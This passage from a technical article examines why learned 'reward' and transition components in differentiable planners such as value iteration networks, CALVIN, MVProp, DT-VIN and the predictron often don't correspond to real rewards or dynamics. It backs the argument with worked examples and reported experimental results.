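If r and c have learning rates a and b, the constant becomes r²/a + (1 − c)²/b, which gives the third and fourth rows. Extra capacity can have the same effect as a higher learning rate. If the reward is the sum of 100 weights, each receives the full gradient, so the sum moves 100 times as fast as a single weight would, and training again ends at r = 3.61. A larger reward network can therefore take on more of the correction just because more of its weights respond to each error.

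A logit is an unrestricted number that the network converts to a probability, here by c = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Storing c as the logit f doesn't change which values the planner can represent, but it makes gradient descent change c more slowly as c approaches 1, so the reward ends up twice as large as in the first row.

Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) use it in *Transformative or Conservative?* as a simplified version of Adam, a common training algorithm. In their calculations, it conserves |u| − |v| for a product of two single weights, but they found no conserved quantity for larger two-layer linear networks. In the one-state planner, sign descent raises r and c by equal amounts, so their difference stays at 0.5.

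Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Once the planner fits the target, even weak decay slowly moves it along the line of perfect fits to the pair with the smallest r² + c², which has a tiny reward and a very long horizon. This outcome no longer depends on the starting point, but it depends on how the network parameterizes c. If the decay acts on the logit f instead of on c, the planner ends near r = 1.44 and c = 0.856.

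In the corridor, weight decay makes the transition weight and the reward equal, at about 0.95 each. These values are close to the true 0.9 and 1 only because of the units. If the reward were in cents, the true values would be 0.9 and 100, and weight decay would make both about 9.5.

### Finite steps and noise

In practice, training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from small batches of data, so these constants hold only approximately. Marcotte and colleagues bound the error in terms of the square of the step size. In the one-state planner, the first step at a learning rate of 0.001 moves (r, c) from (1, 0.5) to (1.016, 0.532) and raises the constant from 1.25 to 1.25128. Each step leaves the circle along a straight tangent, so it ends slightly further out. Earlier, *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derived how step size, noise, momentum and weight decay change such quantities and checked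 the results on large networks. In one image classifier, its equations covered 12,751 combinations of parameters.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that gradient noise steadily pushes the weights along the set of equally good solutions, towards a point that doesn't depend on where training started. This drift is slower with small learning rates and large batches. In the one-state planner, multiplying r and 1 − c by the same number leaves v unchanged, and for symmetries of this kind the noise always pushes towards larger magnitudes. If the targets are noisy returns, r therefore keeps growing and c keeps falling until c reaches the lowest value the network allows. For the corridor's product, the noise instead makes the two factors equal, as weight decay does.

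Large steps also push the factors toward equal size. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies training with steps so large that the weights oscillate around a smoother path. For a product of two weights, the oscillation shrinks the difference between their squares, but it can die out before the difference reaches zero. The final sum of squares can't exceed 2 divided by the learning rate. In the corridor, a learning rate of 0.1 therefore limits the sum to 20, which rules out a weight of 0.1 with a reward of 9 (a sum of about 81) but not a weight of 0.45 with a reward of 2 (about 4). The starting point therefore still affects the final split.

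### Shared weights and deep encoders

A value iteration network uses the same filter weights in every cell but has a separate reward map entry for each, as the equations in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) show. An error that affects a single cell can therefore change the reward map at that cell, but it can't change the filter weights for that cell alone.

In one example, two copies of the one-state planner share c but have separate rewards. Both start at r = 5 and c = 0.5, which gives a value of 10, but their targets are 8 and 12. The two errors initially cancel in the gradient for c, while pushing the rewards in opposite directions. Training ends with rewards of about 3.92 and 5.88 and c still near 0.51. If both worlds really give a reward of 5 and differ only in how long they continue, with c = 0.375 in one and 0.583 in the other, the shared c can't represent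 that difference, so the learned rewards differ instead.

A deep encoder can also learn to do calculations meant for the planner, partly because the planner at first passes only weak gradients to distant rewards. For example, suppose an agent is ten cells from the goal in a long corridor, with γ = 0.9 and an untrained transition model that sends it left or right with equal probability. The reward at the goal then affects the value of the agent's cell less than 1% as much as the reward in the agent's cell does, so its gradient is also less than 1% as large. With correct transitions towards the goal, the figure would be 35%.

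An encoder with ten layers of 3×3 convolutions has a receptive field that extends ten cells in every direction, so it can learn to output a high "reward" in the agent's cell whenever the goal is close. Once that removes the error, no gradient is left to improve the transition model. If each encoder output depends on only one cell, it can't encode the distance to the goal, and that information has to travel through the Bellman updates. Limiting the encoder's receptive field can therefore keep planning in the planner, but it doesn't make the reward map correct.

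The starting scale and learning rate of the encoder, which comes first in a planner, probably matter as well. *Get rich quick* (2024) finds, mainly in simplified linear networks, that a network can learn new features faster when unbalanced starting scales make its earlier layers learn faster.

Another network can also learn to do the planner's work without any gradient passing through the planner. MPAIL2, the robot-learning system from *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trains a separate policy network on data that the planner produces. The policy network caught up with the planner once the learned reward had stabilized.

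### Convergence without recovery

Gehring, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding End-to-End Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods as Implicit Parameterization*, study the training of such planners mathematically. They treat the planner as an indirect way to store a value function. A direct method adjusts a list of weights θ, one per state in the simplest case, to match the target values. The indirect method adjusts a reward list w and a table of transition logits F, and calculates

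θ = (I − ηP)⁻¹w,

where P contains the probabilities that F gives and η is an internal discount factor, which may differ from the true γ. The internal model has one action, and the loss is the squared error of the predicted values.

This loss is not convex in w and F, so gradient descent might conceivably get stuck. Gehring and colleagues prove that under gradient flow the values nevertheless reach the lowest possible loss from any starting point. With A = I − ηP, θ changes at the rate

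dθ/dt = −A⁻¹(I + η²D)(A⁻¹)ᵀ ∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient that the direct method would use. The term I comes from learning the rewards. The term η²D, in which D is a diagonal matrix without negative entries, comes from learning the transitions. The matrix in front of the gradient never loses its grip in any direction, so θ keeps improving until the direct gradient is zero.

The reward term alone is enough to prove convergence. If the transitions were frozen at random values, D would drop out and the same argument would still hold, because a suitable reward list can produce any values under any transitions. This freedom guarantees a good fit but also prevents recovery of the real rewards and transitions. The theorem concerns θ and doesn't show that w approaches the real rewards or that P approaches the real transitions.

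When all the values are too low or too high together, the indirect method corrects the shared error at a rate proportional to 1/(1 − η)², which is 400 for η = 0.95. The factor is squared because a small change to every reward changes every value by 20 times as much, and the gradient contains the same factor again. This helps explain why people use these planners. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also cites the work as suggesting that the indirect form may make gradient descent behave better.

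Gehring and colleagues tested this on a chain of states, a grid with four rooms and a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. They added a constant between 0 and 1 to every reward, trained for 300 steps and measured the remaining error in the values. The constant hurt the indirect method much less than the direct one. The best internal discount η was not always the true discount factor, so a planner can learn values better with a wrong one.

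The proof assumes fixed features and a fully converged calculation, whereas value iteration networks learn their encoder and pass gradients through a limited number of updates. Gehring and colleagues also ran versions with four internal actions and saw similar trends in the value error, but this does not test the learned rewards or transitions either. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) trains the model directly to maximize the agent's expected return. It does this because, when a model is too limited to fit the world exactly, the version that best predicts the data may not lead to the best actions.

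## Value iteration networks: obstacles stored in the reward map

A value iteration network plans a route across a grid by running Bellman updates on a reward map and a transition model that it learns together. In the version that Tamar and colleagues tested on grids, the transition model is the same at every cell, so it can't represent a wall that blocks movement. The network still finds routes around walls because training puts strongly negative numbers in the reward map at wall cells. The component labeled "reward" therefore also contains information about where the agent can move.

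### The layers of the network

The input is a two-channel picture of the grid. One channel has a 1 at each obstacle and a 0 elsewhere, and the other has a 1 at the goal. A small convolutional network, f_R, turns the picture into the reward map R. Its first layer has 150 filters of 3×3 cells, and the second has a single 3×3 filter that combines their outputs into one number per cell. Each entry in the reward map therefore depends only on the 5×5 patch of the picture around it.

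The planning block then computes, for every cell i and every channel a,

Q_a(i) = Σ F_a(δ) R(i+δ) + Σ G_a(δ) V(i+δ), then V(i) = max over a of Q_a(i).

δ runs over the cell and its eight neighbors, so F_a and G_a are 3×3 filters with nine weights each. F_a applies to rewards. G_a applies to values and replaces γP. For the move "one cell to the right" with a discount factor of 0.9, G_a has a weight of 0.9 on the right-hand neighbor and 0 everywhere else. The block has ten channels, each with these two filters, so it has only 180 filter weights.

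The network repeats this update K times, with K = 10 for 8×8 grids, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28. It uses the agent's position only after these updates, when the last layer turns the ten Q values at the agent's cell into probabilities for eight directions of movement.

### Learning from shortest paths

Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random grids with seven shortest paths on each, and trained the network to predict every move along those paths. They compared it with an ordinary convolutional network and a "fully convolutional" one, whose first filters span the whole map. They counted a route on a new grid as a success if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

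| Grid | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The networks differed much less in how well they predicted single moves. On the largest grids, the prediction error was 0.11 for the value iteration network, 0.13 for the convolutional one and 0.09 for the fully convolutional one. Tamar and colleagues explain that the value iteration network's errors fall on less important parts of the route. An open grid often has several shortest paths, so a move that differs from the demonstration isn't always a mistake.

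Sharing weights across the K updates also helped. Giving each update its own weights lowered success on 16×16 grids from 99.3% to 95.6% with the full training data, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it.

A second experiment used overhead photographs of Mars. The researchers divided each photograph into a 16×16 grid and used separate elevation data to mark a cell as an obstacle if it contained a slope of 10 degrees or more. The network received only the photograph, the goal and the agent's position, and it learned from shortest paths alone. It succeeded on 84.8% of routes. An exact planner succeeded on 90.3% when it used the output of a classifier trained on the true obstacle labels. The network must therefore have learned to recognize much of the steep ground from the paths, although success rates don't measure how accurately its reward map marks individual steep cells.

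### Walls as penalties

An agent that tries to walk into a wall stays where it is. The filter for "right" can't represent this, because its weight on the right-hand neighbor is the same whether that neighbor is open ground or a wall. Tamar and colleagues remark in a footnote that the network still plans successful routes "by appropriately shaping the reward". This shaping makes up for incorrect transitions, so it differs from potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policies when the transitions are correct.

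A small example shows how large the penalty has to be. An agent stands next to a wall one cell thick, and the goal is directly behind the wall. The discount factor is 0.9. The internal reward is 1 per step at the goal, where the agent can stay, so the goal has a value of 10. Open cells have a reward of 0 and the wall cell has a reward of −w. Since the internal model lets the agent pass through the wall, the wall cell has a value of −w + 0.9 × 10 = 9 − w, and moving into it is worth 0.9 × (9 − w). If the real way around takes d moves, it is worth 10 × 0.9^d. The planner chooses the real route only if

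w > 9 − 10 × 0.9^(d−1).

| Length of the way around | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|
| 4 moves | 1.71 |
| 10 moves | 5.13 |
| 20 moves | 7.65 |
| 40 moves | 8.84 |
| Any length | 9 |

The required penalty depends on the discount factor and the length of the detour, not on how bad it would be to hit the wall. If the training grids contain no detour longer than 10 moves, a penalty of 5.2 gives the right move in every demonstration. On a new grid with a 20-move detour, the same penalty would send the agent into the wall. Training may produce a penalty larger than the minimum, since the loss keeps falling as the right move's margin over the others grows.

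With discounting, a penalty of 9 is enough for any detour. If the planner doesn't discount and each move has a reward of −0.1, the penalty must exceed 0.1 × (d − 1) for a detour of d moves, which is 0.9 for 10 moves and 19.9 for 200. No fixed penalty is therefore enough for every detour. *Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in planners tested on maps larger than those used in training. A penalty that suits small maps may be too weak on large ones, where going around an obstacle takes longer.

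The exchange between rewards and transitions is less complete here than in the frozen model from an earlier section, whose rewards could differ between actions. In the example with a 10-move detour, the true value of the agent's cell is 3.49, so bumping into the wall and staying put is worth 0.9 × 3.49 = 3.14. A penalty of 5.51 would reproduce that value. But the wall cell has only one entry in the map, and matching the value of bumping into it from another side would require a different penalty. The network can therefore get the best move right everywhere while giving wrong values to the blocked moves. A loss on the demonstrated moves hardly penalizes these errors, as long as the values of the blocked moves stay low.

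Whether a negative entry in the reward map at an obstacle is misplaced depends on the task. Tamar and colleagues also trained networks by reinforcement learning in a world where falling into a hole gave a reward of −1, so a negative entry at a hole matches the true reward at least in sign.

### What the demonstrations leave open

An earlier section showed that scaling the reward map or flipping its sign leaves the output the same if the reward filters undo the change. Scaling the weights of the last filter in f_R, or flipping their sign, changes the map in this way.

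For a sign flip, the symmetry also holds throughout training. If two runs see the same data in the same order and start from the same weights, except for opposite signs in the last filter of f_R and in the reward filters, they remain mirror images with the same loss at every training step. Researchers commonly draw starting weights from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, which makes both starts equally likely. If one run ends with the goal as the highest number on the map and the walls as the lowest, its mirror image ends with the goal lowest and the walls highest, so the two outcomes should be equally common.

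The map can also shift sideways. Suppose every reward filter has a weight of 1 on the agent's own cell and 0 elsewhere. If f_R instead places the whole map one cell too far to the right, and every reward filter has its 1 on the right-hand neighbor, the updates give the same results except near the edges of the grid, although the goal now appears beside its real location. This works only if the shifted weights still fit inside the 3×3 window. If the filter for "right" uses the reward of the cell on the right and the filter for "left" uses the reward of the cell on the left, a shift in either direction would push one of these weights outside the window.

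Adding the same number to every cell of the reward map also often leaves the moves unchanged. If the reward filters of all channels have the same sum, the addition shifts every value by the same amount at each update, apart from effects that spread in from the edges. A last layer that responds only to differences between the Q values then gives the same moves.

The transition filters are no easier to interpret. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, point out that the weights in these filters don't have to be probabilities or add up to 1. Even a weight of 0.9 on the right-hand neighbor could mean a move that always succeeds, with a discount factor of 0.9, or an undiscounted move with a 10% chance that the episode ends. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*,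 add that rewards and values pass through separate filters, so one channel can take its reward from the cell on the left and its value from the cell on the right, which no real move could do. The channels also have no fixed order, because swapping two of them along with the matching weights in the last layer leaves the network's output unchanged. Only the last layer shows which channel, if any, stands for which move.

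Tamar and colleagues removed some of this freedom in other experiments. They initialized the transition filters to the correct discounted grid moves before training the whole network on a task where the agent pushes a particle around obstacles. They fixed the transitions to the known links between pages for a web navigation task.

"Value Iteration Networks" also describes a hierarchical version for larger grids that deliberately uses values as reward input. One planner works on a coarse copy of the map, and its final values enter a second, finer planner as an extra reward channel. This channel helps because it carries information about the goal across the map more quickly. On 28×28 grids, the hierarchical version raised success from 97% to 98.1%, with 16 fine updates instead of 36.

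### What a picture of the reward map can show

Tamar and colleagues show the learned reward map for one sample grid. It is very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The value function peaks at the goal and rises towards it around the obstacles. They take this as clear evidence that the network learned a useful planning computation. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) shows a similar reward map from a value iteration network trained on mazes.

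The architecture supports Tamar and colleagues' conclusion. The output of f_R at each cell depends only on input within two cells in each direction, so any slope in the values farther from the goal has to come from the repeated updates. The picture also shows that f_R distinguishes walls, goals and open cells, which is easy on these grids because the input already marks them.

The same picture of the reward map is much weaker evidence about preferences. The map would work equally well with its sign flipped if the filters applied to it were flipped too, so the picture means little without those filters. Adding a constant could make the slightly negative values in open cells positive without changing the moves, so they are weak evidence of a penalty for each step. The size of the penalty at a wall may mostly reflect the length of detours in the training grids.

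Even the filtered rewards, which don't depend on the map's sign or scale, wouldn't show whether a low number marks a wall or a place the agent could enter but shouldn't. If the obstacles were deep swamps that the demonstrators never crossed, instead of walls, the demonstrations would be identical and so would the trained network. This matters especially to researchers who use the same architecture to infer a demonstrator's rewards.

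### Giving walls a component of their own

Ishida and Henriques tested how well the penalties prevent moves into walls. They trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes and checked, for each cell, whether every valid move scored higher than every move into a wall. This failed in 24.6% of cells, which they call an unacceptably high chance of collisions for a real robot.

The figure probably overstates how often the network would move into a wall, because the test also compares moves that the agent would never make. In the earlier example with a 10-move detour and a penalty of 5.2, the correct move is worth 3.49, moving into the wall 3.42 and stepping back from the wall 2.82. The planner chooses correctly but fails the test, because a collision scores higher than a harmless step back. Training on shortest paths does not teach it to rank those two moves. The test still shows that the network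 has learned which moves are best without learning which are impossible. In the same mazes, the network often got stuck at false peaks in its value function.

Their own network, CALVIN, has a separate component A(s,a), between 0 and 1, for whether an action is available in a cell. An unavailable action leads to a failure state with a fixed reward R_F, so no value passes through a wall:

Q(s,a) = (1 − A) × R_F + A × (expected reward + γ × expected next value).

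CALVIN failed the ranking test in 1.6% of cells. It reached the goal in 99.0% of mazes, compared with an average of 75.6% for the value iteration network, whose results varied widely between runs.

CALVIN trains on the same demonstrations but has two additional losses. One compares its predicted movements with those in the demonstrations, which grounds the transition model. In a harder version of the task, where the agent sees only nearby cells, CALVIN succeeded in 92.2% of mazes with this loss and 8.3% without it. The other loss trains the availability scores to predict the demonstrator's action, and without it success fell only to 84.1%. This loss grounds availability loosely at best, since a demonstrator also avoids moves that are possible but unhelpful. The component that computes the scores has only two layers, so the goal is usually outside its receptive field. Its scores probably average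 over many goals, which would bring them closer to real availability.

The new component also took over something that would normally belong to the reward. In CALVIN, the agent has to choose a special action, "done", when it reaches the goal. The reward for finishing successfully, R_win, is the same at every cell, so the location of the goal has to be in A, which is high for "done" at the goal and low elsewhere. This part of the network also has an exchange of its own, because

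Q(s,done) = R_F + A × (R_win − R_F).

Halving A for "done" in every cell and doubling the difference R_win − R_F leaves the result unchanged. For example, if R_F = −1, setting A = 1 and R_win = 1 gives the same result as setting A = 0.5 and R_win = 3. Only the loss on availability scores counteracts this ambiguity.

Nardelli and colleagues give each cell a propagation number between 0 and 1 that controls how much value passes through it. Their first design, VProp, can represent an obstacle with a propagation number near 0 or with a large penalty, and either can fit the training maps. Their second design, MVProp, allows only positive rewards to spread, which leaves low propagation as the only way to block a path. They trained these planners and a value iteration network by reinforcement learning, then tested them on 64×64 maps.

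| Planner | How it can represent an obstacle | Success on 64×64 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | Penalty | 4.0% |
| VProp | Penalty or low propagation | 53.2% |
| MVProp | Low propagation | 100% |

VProp's result varied widely across five training runs, with a margin of about 32 percentage points. This is consistent with different runs learning different representations, but Nardelli and colleagues don't report which one each run learned.

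A network that can represent the true transitions won't necessarily learn them in training. Lee and colleagues call the wall penalties a "workaround" and tried to make them unnecessary with a variant, Hyper-VIN, that uses the map to compute separate filters for every cell. Hyper-VIN could in principle represent each maze exactly, but over seven runs on mazes with four directions of movement, it found shortest paths from 75.1% of cells on average, compared with 85.8% for a comparable ordinary value iteration network.

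Wang and colleagues had more success with a similar idea in DT-VIN, presented in 2024 and published in 2025. It computes each cell's filters from the surrounding patch of the maze and uses a softmax to make the weights positive and sum to one. In 35×35 mazes with shortest paths of 200 to 300 steps, DT-VIN succeeded 99.8% of the time, while the original network never reached the goal. DT-VIN also has a new loss that helps to train hundreds of layers, but performance dropped significantly when the researchers kept this loss and went back to one set of filters for all cells.

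In DT-VIN the same positive weights multiply both the reward and the value, so a flipped reward map would no longer give the same plan. However, a wall can now be represented in the transitions, the rewards or partly in both. Wang and colleagues measured success rates and path lengths, which don't show which component represents the walls. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) extends this family to places where the agent can't tell exactly where it is. Its network is designed to overemphasize reducing uncertainty before seeking the reward. Learned transitions under this uncertainty raise further problems, which the section on QMDP-net covers.

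### Replacing the planning update

If the network works because it performs value iteration, we might expect replacing that calculation with something more general to hurt performance. Lee and colleagues kept the grid and the local filters but replaced the maximum over channels with an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit with a memory and learned gates that control what it keeps. Nothing in the resulting Gated Path Planning Network has to act as a value, and the version they tested uses the "reward" input only at the start.

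In 15×15 mazes with four directions of movement, Lee and colleagues' network found shortest paths from 99.2% of cells, compared with 93.9% for the value iteration network. They had thought that the planning structure might help when training data were scarce, but the gap was wider with only 10,000 training mazes, at 97.8% against 90.3%. They conclude that a good path planner doesn't need the structure of value iteration, though they also consider that the structure may help but be hard to train. High success on such mazes is therefore poor evidence that a network's parts play the roles they are meant to have in value iteration.

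The generic unit loses its advantage on longer routes. In Wang and colleagues' 35×35 mazes, it succeeded on 0.4% of routes of 100 to 200 steps, while DT-VIN, which keeps the Bellman update, succeeded on almost all of them.

Lee and colleagues also found a case in which a value iteration network beat value iteration itself. The agent could drive forward or turn by 90 degrees, and each turn took a step. With 20 updates, value iteration on the true maze found shortest paths from 85.1% of starting states, and the trained network from 97.8%. The researchers inspected the network's filters and rewards but found no explanation for its strong performance in these mazes. One likely reason is that the network's internal grid stores only one value per cell, regardless of which way the agent is facing. Value can then travel around a corner without using an update on the turn, so 20 updates reach farther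 than they would in a correct model.

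## The predictron: internal rewards and discounts with no counterpart in the world

The predictron runs an internal model forward for several steps, adds up the rewards that the model produces and outputs a value. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) calls this model "fully abstract" because its states, rewards and steps don't have to match anything in the environment. In a value iteration network, by contrast, each internal cell still stands for a place on the map. We can therefore use the predictron to see what a component called "reward" does when it doesn't have to represent reward.

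The predictron predicts the return (the total discounted reward) that will follow an observation when behavior is fixed, and it does not choose actions.

### From internal steps to a value

An encoder turns the observation into an internal state. A second network, the core, takes an internal state and outputs the next internal state, a reward r, a discount γ and a mixing weight λ. The core runs up to 16 times, starting from the encoder's state and then using its own previous output state, and a value head computes a value v from every internal state. Superscripts count internal steps, so γ² is the discount at the second step, not γ squared.

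These numbers give one estimate of the return for each depth k:

g^k = r¹ + γ¹(r² + … + γ^k v^k).

The estimate at depth 0 is v⁰, which is what an ordinary value network would output. At depth 1 it is r¹ + γ¹v¹, and at depth 2 it is r¹ + γ¹(r² + γ²v²).

The final output is a weighted average of these estimates. Each λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight passes on to deeper estimates. If λ⁰ = 0.8 and λ¹ = 0.5 in a two-step predictron, then g⁰ gets 20% of the weight, and g¹ and g² split the remaining 80% equally. Since λ depends on the internal state, the network can use few steps for one input and many for another.

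The loss averages ½(g − g^k)² over all depths k, where g is the return observed in the environment and g^k is the estimate at depth k. It pulls every estimate towards g, and its gradient trains the encoder, the core's model and the value head together. The squared error of the mixture trains the λ weights. In a variant called usage weighting, each depth's error is weighted by that depth's share of the mixture.

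The observed return is the only quantity in the loss that comes from the environment. No term compares r¹ with a reward from the environment, γ¹ with the real discount factor, or the next internal state with a later observation. Nothing sets how much real time an internal step covers. Silver and colleagues also divided the returns by their standard deviation before training, so the internal rewards aren't in the environment's units either.

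### Many ways to predict 10

Suppose the observed return is 10 and the predictron takes one internal step. All of these combinations predict it perfectly:

| Internal reward r¹ | Internal discount γ¹ | Next value v¹ | Estimate g¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 + 1 × 10 = 10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Any number | 10 |

Read literally, the first row describes a world that pays nothing now and 10 later, and the last row describes one that pays 10 at once and then ends. The reward output can be any number, so −90 with a discount of 1 and a next value of 100 works as well. (The discount passes through a sigmoid function, which can get as close as it likes to 0 or 1 without reaching them.)

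Training at all depths rules out some combinations. At depth 0 it requires v⁰ = 10, and at depth 1 it requires r¹ + γ¹v¹ = 10. Together these give

r¹ = v⁰ − γ¹v¹.

The internal reward is now tied to the other parts, but every row of the table still satisfies the equation if v⁰ = 10. The environment affects the equation only through v⁰. Deeper steps add equations of the same form, r^k = v^(k−1) − γ^k v^k, provided no earlier discount is zero.

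A predictron with 16 steps produces 16 rewards, 16 discounts and 17 values for each input, or 49 numbers. A perfect fit at all 17 depths imposes 17 equations, which leaves 32 numbers free. One could choose all the discounts and all the values after v⁰ freely, and the equations would then determine the rewards.

The exchange between reward and discount from an earlier section still works if the predictron fits perfectly at all depths, even though the core uses the same weights at every step and for every input. If the internal states and values stay the same, any new discount function γ'(s) can be offset by setting the reward for going from internal state s to s' to v(s) − γ'(s)v(s'). A flexible enough core can represent either version.

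The later values are no better grounded than the rewards. In a conventional model, v¹ would estimate the return from the next moment onwards, but in the predictron it affects the loss only after the network has multiplied it by γ¹ and added r¹, so a change in γ¹ or r¹ can compensate for a wrong v¹. *Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) describes its own network as a "grounded" predictron because each internal step corresponds to a step in the environment and the loss compares the predicted rewards and discounts with real ones.

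Usage weighting weakens even the constraints that relate the components to one another. Suppose the mixture in a two-step predictron gives half its weight to depth 0, half to depth 2 and none to depth 1. The numbers r¹ = 2, γ¹ = 0.5, r² = 8, γ² = 0.5 and v² = 16 give g² = 2 + 0.5 × (8 + 8) = 10, which is correct. For g¹ to be correct as well, v¹ would have to be 16, but with no weight on depth 1 it could be −100 without affecting the loss. In practice the weights rarely reach zero, so the requirement is weakened but not removed.

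### Why make the model abstract?

Silver and colleagues complained that earlier researchers trained the model almost independently of the planner that would use it, so the model wasn't well matched to the agent's goal. By 2016, some learned models could produce nearly pixel-perfect game frames, but agents using them had not yet beaten the best model-free agents on difficult tasks with raw inputs. A model that only has to predict a game's score can ignore the shapes and colors of the enemies.

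The same reasoning applies to time. A single internal step could "jump" the agent to the end of a corridor, as Silver and colleagues put it. Suppose walking down a corridor takes three moves, each with a reward of 1, and the real discount factor is 0.9. One internal step can replace all three if its reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and its discount is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The result is the same as for three separate moves, whatever the value at the far end. Sutton's *TD Models* (1995) had already developed a theory of models that combine several time scales, also for fixed behavior.

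A single internal step that covers three real moves can summarize them accurately, and someone who knew that it covered three could check it against a record of those moves. The predictron doesn't indicate how many moves a step covers. An internal discount of 0.729 could represent three moves discounted at 0.9 each, one move in a world with heavier discounting, or a correction for an error in the next value.

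Silver and colleagues argue that if the abstract model predicts accurately, the best plan according to the model is also the best plan in the real game. This requires accurate predictions for all the plans under comparison, including ones the agent has never tried. The predictron has no actions, so their experiments test this only indirectly. The argument also concerns total scores, which can be right with any of the combinations in the table above.

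### Mazes and pool

One experiment uses random 20×20 mazes in which 30% of the cells are walls. For each of the 20 cells on the diagonal, the network has to predict whether an open path connects that cell to the bottom-right corner. Silver and colleagues suspected that an internal model could learn something like a flood fill, an algorithm that spreads from a starting cell to every cell it can reach.

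The correct answer to this question depends only on the picture of the maze. Nobody moves through the maze, no time passes and no rewards occur, so the predictron's internal rewards and discounts have no counterpart in the task. They might hold intermediate results of the search, such as evidence for a connection found at a particular step.

The final version of Silver and colleagues' work, published in 2017, includes a second maze task that does involve movement. Each trajectory starts at a random point and runs for 60 steps, and a fixed rule determines each move based on the pattern of walls in the four neighboring cells. The network must predict which cells the trajectory passes through, but the target doesn't record when it reached each one. An internal model that filled in the path backwards, or in several places at once, could therefore have the same loss as one that followed it move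 by move.

In the pool experiment, the network's input is five small video frames of a table with four balls. For each ball it predicts 14 kinds of event, including collisions, entering a particular quarter of the table and falling into a particular pocket. Each event counts as a reward of 1, and the network predicts its discounted total for five discount factors between 0 and 1. This makes 4 × 14 × 5 = 280 value functions. A shot can last up to 151 frames, while the predictron takes at most 16 internal steps, so the steps can't always match the frames one to one.

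A conventional model would need only one stream of rewards for each event and could apply the five discount factors to it afterwards. In the predictron, each of the 280 predictions has its own internal reward, discount and λ at every step. The predictions share an internal state, but no loss requires the five internal rewards for the same event to agree. When the real discount factor is 0, for example, the natural solution puts the whole prediction into r¹ and sets γ¹ to 0, but an internal reward of 0 followed by a discount close to 1 would fit equally well.

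To test whether the predictions were good enough to guide decisions, Silver and colleagues used the predictron to evaluate 256 possible opening shots (128 angles at two speeds). They chose the shot with the highest predicted total for pocketing colored balls and ran it in the simulator. Over 50 episodes, this pocketed 27 balls, compared with 10 for the same procedure using an equally deep convolutional network. The predictron's overall output was therefore considerably more useful for choosing shots.

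Silver and colleagues also measured the effective depth of the predictions, which is the number of steps they used, with a step given less weight if its λ or the discounts before it were small. For most kinds of pool event, predictions with a larger real discount factor had greater effective depth, as one would expect if they look further ahead. But over a long run, an internal discount of 0.5 with λ = 1 gives an effective depth of about 2, and so does an internal discount of 1 with λ = ⅔, so the result doesn't mean that the internal discounts match the real ones.

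### Fixing the rewards at 0 and the discounts at 1

The most informative experiment for this subject is an ablation, which removes part of a network to see what it contributes. Silver and colleagues fixed every internal reward at 0 and every internal discount at 1, so that the estimate at each depth was the value at that depth. This greatly increased the error in both the maze connectivity task and pool. The λ weights also helped, especially in pool, and usage weighting improved the results further. The full predictron consistently performed best.

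The ablated network corresponds to the first row of the table, with a reward of 0, a discount of 1 and a next value of 10. That row fits the target perfectly, so the lack of rewards and discounts doesn't rule out correct predictions. Removing them must have made correct predictions harder to learn, or harder to compute with networks of that size.

One likely reason is that the reward outputs let each internal step contribute directly to the answer. Without them, the internal state has to retain anything the network computes at an early step until a value head uses it. The discounts can reduce or cut off the contribution of later steps. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, also help retain information, and they made the conventional networks less sensitive to depth. The predictron still outperformed those networks, whether or not it had skip connections itself.

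The ablation removed the rewards and discounts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also removed the small networks that compute them, and the full model might have done better simply because it was larger. Size is an unlikely explanation for the predictron's overall advantage, because in a separate test a predictron with about 1.28 million parameters had lower errors than a conventional network with 4.85 million. But that network also lacked the mixture of depths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards and discounts.

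Even so, the reward and discount outputs improve the network's performance, including on the connectivity task, which has no real rewards or discounts. So if removing the "reward" component from another planner hurt its performance, that would be only weak evidence that the component represents reward.

Some recent networks keep the predictron's repeated steps but have no internal rewards or discounts. One example is the policy in *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026), which refines its internal state up to eight times before each action and learns when to stop. It has a value head at every depth, and all the heads learn from the same target, much like the ablated predictron. The difference between the values at two successive depths is the change in the network's estimate after more computation, and Salla and Stepputtis treat it only as a diagnostic. On one robot stacking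 task, most of the gain over a fixed-depth policy came from training these value heads, although the policy doesn't use their outputs when it acts.

### Making the parts agree without labels

Every depth is supposed to predict the same return, so if two depths disagree, at least one is wrong, even when the correct return is unknown. Silver and colleagues use this to train on unlabeled data. Their consistency update calculates the mixture of all the estimates, holds it fixed and moves each estimate g^k towards it. This requires only an input, such as a maze without connectivity labels.

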